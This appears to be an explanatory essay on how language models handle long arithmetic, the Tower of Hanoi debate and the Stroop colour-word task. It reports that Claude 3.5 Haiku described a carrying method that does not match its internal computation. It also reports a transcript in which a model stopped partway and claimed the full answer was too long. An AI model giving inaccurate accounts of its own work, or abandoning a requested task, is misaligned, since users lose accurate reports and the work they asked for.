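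Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates that the answer is around 92, while a parallel path computes from 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5. The answer 95 fits both results. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which does not match what the researchers saw inside it.

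Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. On a circle that repeats every 10 units, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which stands for a last digit of 5. A circle that repeats every 100 units gives the rough size of a small number.

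When numbers are encoded as positions on circles, adding two numbers always adds their angles. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) writes the position of x on a circle with b^φ turns per unit as exp(2πi·b^φ·x), so the position of x + y is the product of the positions of x and y. The calculation needs no carries because each circle gives its part of the answer directly.

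These studies explain only part of how a model computes a long sum. They cover answers of at most three digits, which the model produces all at once. A model such as GPT-5 writes a 60-digit answer as about twenty tokens, and it could use a similar mechanism for each one. But it would also have to find the matching groups of digits among about forty tokens in the question and determine whether there is a carry from the right. Sums of two single tokens don't require either step, so these studies don't cover the misalignment and close-carry errors that occur when those steps fail.

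The path for rough size could still help explain close-carry errors. A group of three digits passes on a carry if its total is 1,000 or more. An estimate that is off by 3% gives the right decision for totals of 700 or 1,300 but can give the wrong one for 980 or 1,020. In the last two cases, the leading column of the group sums to 9 or 10, so the mistake would count as a close-carry error. Testing this explanation would require tracing the carry inside a model while it writes a long sum, which none of the three studies did.

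### Reasoning effort and code

Many deployed models let users choose how much the model writes before it answers. Kreitner and colleagues measured the effect of this setting on 500 addition and subtraction problems. The numbers had at most 15 significant digits and could be decimals. They counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right, so their scores are not comparable with those of Bie and colleagues.

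| Model | Accuracy with least reasoning | Accuracy with most reasoning | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 and 3,779 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 13 and 5,515 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 22 and 3,899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 108 and 4,761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 22 and 3,084 |

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's error rate from 23.4% to 1.6%. It had an even larger effect on multiplication, raising accuracy from 14.2% to 97.8%. For addition and subtraction, GPT-5 averaged at least 250 tokens per significant digit. The prompt forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check what happened inside the commercial systems, so they treat those scores as upper limits.

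Kreitner and colleagues calculated a second score, roughly the share of leading digits that were correct before the first error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this score fell from 99.6% to 97.4% as reasoning increased, even though more of its answers were exactly right. Its remaining errors must therefore have been larger on average.

Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy on easy problems. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of number tasks and notations, from addition to counting digits. On longer numbers, accuracy rose from 63.4% with minimal reasoning to 85.0% with high reasoning. On shorter numbers, it fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. High reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens. These averages cover many tasks, so they do not show how much of either change came from addition.

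A model that can run code does not have to do the addition itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program to calculate the sum. In tests by Bie and colleagues, it still made errors when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Copying a long number is also a rule-based task, and the model has to do it digit by digit even when the program's answer is correct.

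### Models released in 2026

The models in *AI-rithmetic* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can add much longer numbers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models in October 2026 on 220 problems fixed in advance. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 at each length. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

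OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of the 220 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right, and their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. On these 40 sums, they scored about 93%, 90% and 68% respectively. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by a single sum, which could easily be due to chance.

These 40 sums should contain about 5,200 close carries. If all three of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors were missed close carries, it missed about one in 1,700. At that rate, it would get more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, so a test with 20 sums at each length would probably find no errors at 100 digits. The perfect scores on shorter sums therefore do not show that the model follows the rule without error. Its three wrong answers were complete, stayed well within the token limit and had the same form as its correct ones, so a user would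 have seen no sign in them of an error.

Five open-weight models each solved between 149 and 199 problems. They failed mostly because they reached the token limit on long sums and products, so these failures are weak evidence about whether they had learned the procedure. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 23 problems when it answered directly and only 3 when it wrote out its reasoning.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, also suggests rapid improvement in multiplication. It consists of only seven products, each asked five times. In results added in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly. No model solved the hardest product in the first round, in May 2025, but the expected answer was wrong because of rounding, so the two rounds can't be reliably compared on that question.

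Mohsenvand's main result concerns Sketchpad, a system that gives exact sums at every length. It uses the same small Qwen model with some additional trained parameters. An ordinary program writes the two numbers into a grid and shows the model an image of one column at a time, with two digits and a carry. The model outputs the answer digit and the new carry, which the program writes into the grid before moving one column to the left.

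Each step depends only on the column in view, so addition has only 242 possible inputs (eleven options for each of the two digits, including a blank, and two for the carry). If the model gets all 242 right, it adds numbers of any length correctly. All the operations together, including multiplication and division, have 2,446 such inputs, and the model got every one right. It also solved all 220 problems in the comparison. As with column markers, much of the procedure comes from outside the network. The program aligns the digits and starts with the units, so the model avoids the two tasks that cause misalignment and close-carry errors in ordinary language models.

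Mohsenvand also proves that no finite test can give such a guarantee if each step can read the text of earlier steps, as it can in ordinary written reasoning. His proof constructs a model that passes every test with up to M tokens but contains one faulty attention head. After n tokens, of which k are of a certain kind, this head adds

4Rk / (3M + 5 + n)

to the score of a wrong answer, where R is the lead that the right answer would otherwise have. If all n tokens are of that kind, the addition exceeds R as soon as n is greater than M + 5/3. The model is then right on every test and wrong on slightly longer inputs. A trained model need not contain such a fault, but tests of its answers alone cannot rule one out beyond the lengths they cover.

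## Tower of Hanoi and colour-word lists: longer instances given to deployed models

Many tasks besides addition can be made longer without changing the rule. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four such puzzles to test language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics objected to the design within days, and the group published a revised version of the paper in November.

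### Moving a tower of discs

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, which start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a disc on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole tower to the third peg. A recursive rule solves the puzzle at every size:

1. Move the top n − 1 discs to the middle peg, using this same rule.
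2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 discs from the middle peg onto the largest disc, again using this rule.

If T(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so two, three and four discs take 3, 7 and 15, and in general T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. An equivalent rule needs no recursion. The smallest disc moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, which depends on whether n is odd or even. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disc where it is. Each move is easy to find, but every extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

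In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and ran them through a simulator. They counted an answer as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if it used more moves than necessary.

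### Where accuracy collapsed

The main comparison paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, a related model that answers without long reasoning. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. Claude with reasoning solved five-disc towers almost perfectly, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

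The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, but began to reason less near the point of collapse, although they were mostly far below their token limits. The decline was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far reasoning can scale with difficulty.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports a trial in which the prompt included a solution algorithm. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers had expected an improvement, because following a procedure should take much less computation than devising one. The models could probably already produce the Tower of Hanoi procedure without help, so the prompt may have added no new information. If so, the collapse suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps.

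Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and gave the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move in turn and backs up from dead ends. It does not determine which move is right, so the models still had to search for the solution. This half of the trial therefore provides little evidence of how well they follow prescribed steps.

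### A small error rate and a steep curve

A single wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment for which he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out how harshly this standard treats long answers. If a model gets each move wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, it solves a ten-disc puzzle with probability

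0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%.

One more disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of solving the puzzle without a mistake. Even a constant error rate per move therefore looks like a sudden breakdown when the success rate is plotted against the number of discs.

The table shows two constant error rates. The last column uses Raju and Netrapalli's simpler formula for noise that builds up over a long text, with the noise level set to give 99% at five discs.

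| Discs | Moves | 0.1% errors per move | 1% errors per move | Noise that builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% | 24% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | about 0% | 0.03% |

Neither a 0.1% nor a 1% constant error rate per move matches the reported results. At 0.1%, a model would still solve most eight-disc puzzles, and at 1% it would fail more than a quarter of the five-disc ones. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. A constant rate of about 2% would produce that, but it would also make the model fail nearly half of the five-disc puzzles.

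The assumption that noise builds up fits the steep fall much better. Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. It also fitted their three models well on the simple task of reversing a list.

Noise that grows with the text already written does not fully explain the errors either. Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve discs, although it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The model may change its method when the puzzle is large, as Raju and Netrapalli suspected Gemini 2.5 Pro of doing on addition problems. The shorter reasoning on large puzzles would be consistent with that.

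Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from random token choice. The software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but at a setting called temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. At that setting, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs, where it had scored 18.2% with random draws, so unlucky draws are not the main cause of the errors. Small faults in the model's computation may still make the wrong move the most probable one at some steps.

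### Output limits

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disc solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disc solution some 82,000, while the limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000. The revised paper leaves out towers of more than twelve discs for this reason. But an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

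He suggests that the models stopped early anyway, and cites a transcript in which one stopped partway and wrote that the full list would be too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came within the first fifth of the solution. A model that had only cut its answer short would have made no wrong moves before stopping.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy, but ran too few trials to give firm figures. This shows the models could state the rule. However, they may have recalled the program, which is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it does not require carrying out any of the 32,767 moves.

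Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output limit more directly in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position reached so far, and ran ten trials for each size from three to ten discs. The model still had trouble from about eight discs on, so the length of a single answer cannot be the whole cause. However, every stage still had to be correct, so small errors could add up as before. Starting in the middle may also be harder, because the model has to work out from the position how far the procedure has got.

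The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and difficulties began at four discs. In most of these trials, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. They seem to have lost track of the procedure, since careless slips would not produce this pattern.

### Crossings with no solution

The most damaging objection was that some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models received a score of zero for failing to solve them. These puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat for three people. A boat for k people can carry any number of pairs across if k is at least 4, but at most 2k − 1 pairs if k is 2 or 3.

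Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the same puzzle.

With a boat for four, the model also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. These are easy because a simple routine solves them. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves alone does not determine the difficulty, since the model wrote out nearly 200 correct crossings but often failed on puzzles with much shorter solutions.

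Lawsen raised a similar problem with Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any other solution, although the simulator accepted any that worked. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The best models in Mohsenvand's comparison of October 2026 got most sums of 300 or 1,000 digits right, so the eight-disc limit may not apply to current models.

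### Naming the colour of a word

The puzzles compare long problems with short ones, but the Stroop task, a psychological test from the 1930s, pits the rule against a particular wrong method. People see the names of colours printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. If the word RED appears in blue, the right answer is "blue". Reading is so well practised that people have to suppress it. This slows them down, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

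Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave language models this task with images of up to 40 words. They presented their first results at a conference in March 2025, and PNAS Nexus published the full paper in June 2026. The models had to either read the words or name their colours. Like people, language models have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours.

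| Item | What reading the word would give | Naming colours in long lists |
|---|---|---|
| RED in red | the right answer | excellent |
| RED in blue | a wrong answer | severe decline |
| RED in blue, in a list with matching items | a wrong answer | close to 0% |
| XXXX in blue | no colour | almost perfect |

According to the PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the colours of mismatched words with 91% accuracy in lists of 5, 57% in lists of 10 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), which is based on an interview with Patel, gives lower figures for the lists of 40, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These probably belong to the mixed lists.

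Each word is scored separately, so a list with seven of ten colours right scores 70%. The decline therefore means that accuracy per word falls on longer lists, which independent errors at a constant rate cannot explain.

The lists of X's provide a control that the Tower of Hanoi lacks. heise's *Stroop effect* reports that each string had as many X's as the colour word it replaced. Longer lists hurt the models' performance only when they contained words, so the models could see the colours, keep their place and write long answers.

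The mismatched lists work like the adversarial test set in the parity experiment with a planted clue. A model that guessed among five colours would be right 20% of the time, so a score near zero means it is consistently using the wrong method. Dolan confirms that the models had gone back to reading the words.

It is less clear why longer lists favour the habit. Patel and colleagues believe transformers lack a mechanism like human executive control, which holds on to a goal and suppresses competing responses. A simpler possibility is that one slip leads to more. Once a model has read a word instead of naming its colour, its own answer contains an example of reading, and it may continue the pattern. Measuring accuracy at each position in the list would help test this. If the idea is right, the tenth word should be about as hard in a list of 40 as in a list of 10, and errors should come in unbroken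 runs.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of transformer design from those of training, since it tested finished products. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, and that models that ran code usually solved the task perfectly. He regards code and written reasoning as ways of avoiding the test, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. That is fair if the question is whether a model can suppress a habit, but a user who just needs the colours would not mind the model using these methods.

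The main figures come from models that were already available in early 2025. According to the news release, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results. De Langis (2026) found that language models mostly outperform people on tests of working memory but may be poor at holding back automatic responses, and that reasoning models often make up for this only in part. Luo (2025) tested 108 models that process images on the Stroop task and two similar ones, and found that their performance closely matched human behaviour. The conflict between reading and colour naming therefore affects people too, and the unusual result is the steep decline in performance with length.

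### When the training data are unknown

Researchers who train a small network on sums of up to 20 digits know that a 21-digit sum is longer than anything in its training data. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the solution to an eight-disc tower is longer than any Claude was trained on. Printed solutions for small towers are common, and the training data may also contain some for larger ones. A model that fails at eight discs may do so because the solution is long or because it has seen too few examples, while one that succeeds may have followed the rule or recalled a list of moves.

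Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could solve a five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web. They write that it is difficult to tell which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data, so they mainly compare sizes of the same puzzle. But larger versions of a puzzle are probably also rarer in print, so length and unfamiliarity increase together.

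Changing the starting position helps testers tell whether a model is applying the recursive method or recalling a published solution. Ten discs can stand on three pegs in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 legal ways, and only 1,024 of these occur in the standard solution. Most of the others are unlikely to appear in print with a solution, but the same recursive method solves them all. The starting position also affects the number of moves needed. If the five largest discs are already on the third peg and the other five are on the first, the solution takes 31 moves, the same number as for a five-disc tower.

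The colour-word test depends less on the training data, because it compares lists of the same length with and without a competing habit. Its designers only had to assume that the models had read far more words than they had named colours, a safe assumption for any language model. But as with any adversarial test set, designers have to suspect a habit before they can test for it.

The same approach would work for the Tower of Hanoi. A tester could ask the model to move the tower to the middle peg instead of the third. The number of discs, the number of moves and the rule stay the same, but the middle and third pegs trade places in the solution, so every move in the familiar list is wrong. A model that follows the rule should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on a remembered list should do worse on the new one.
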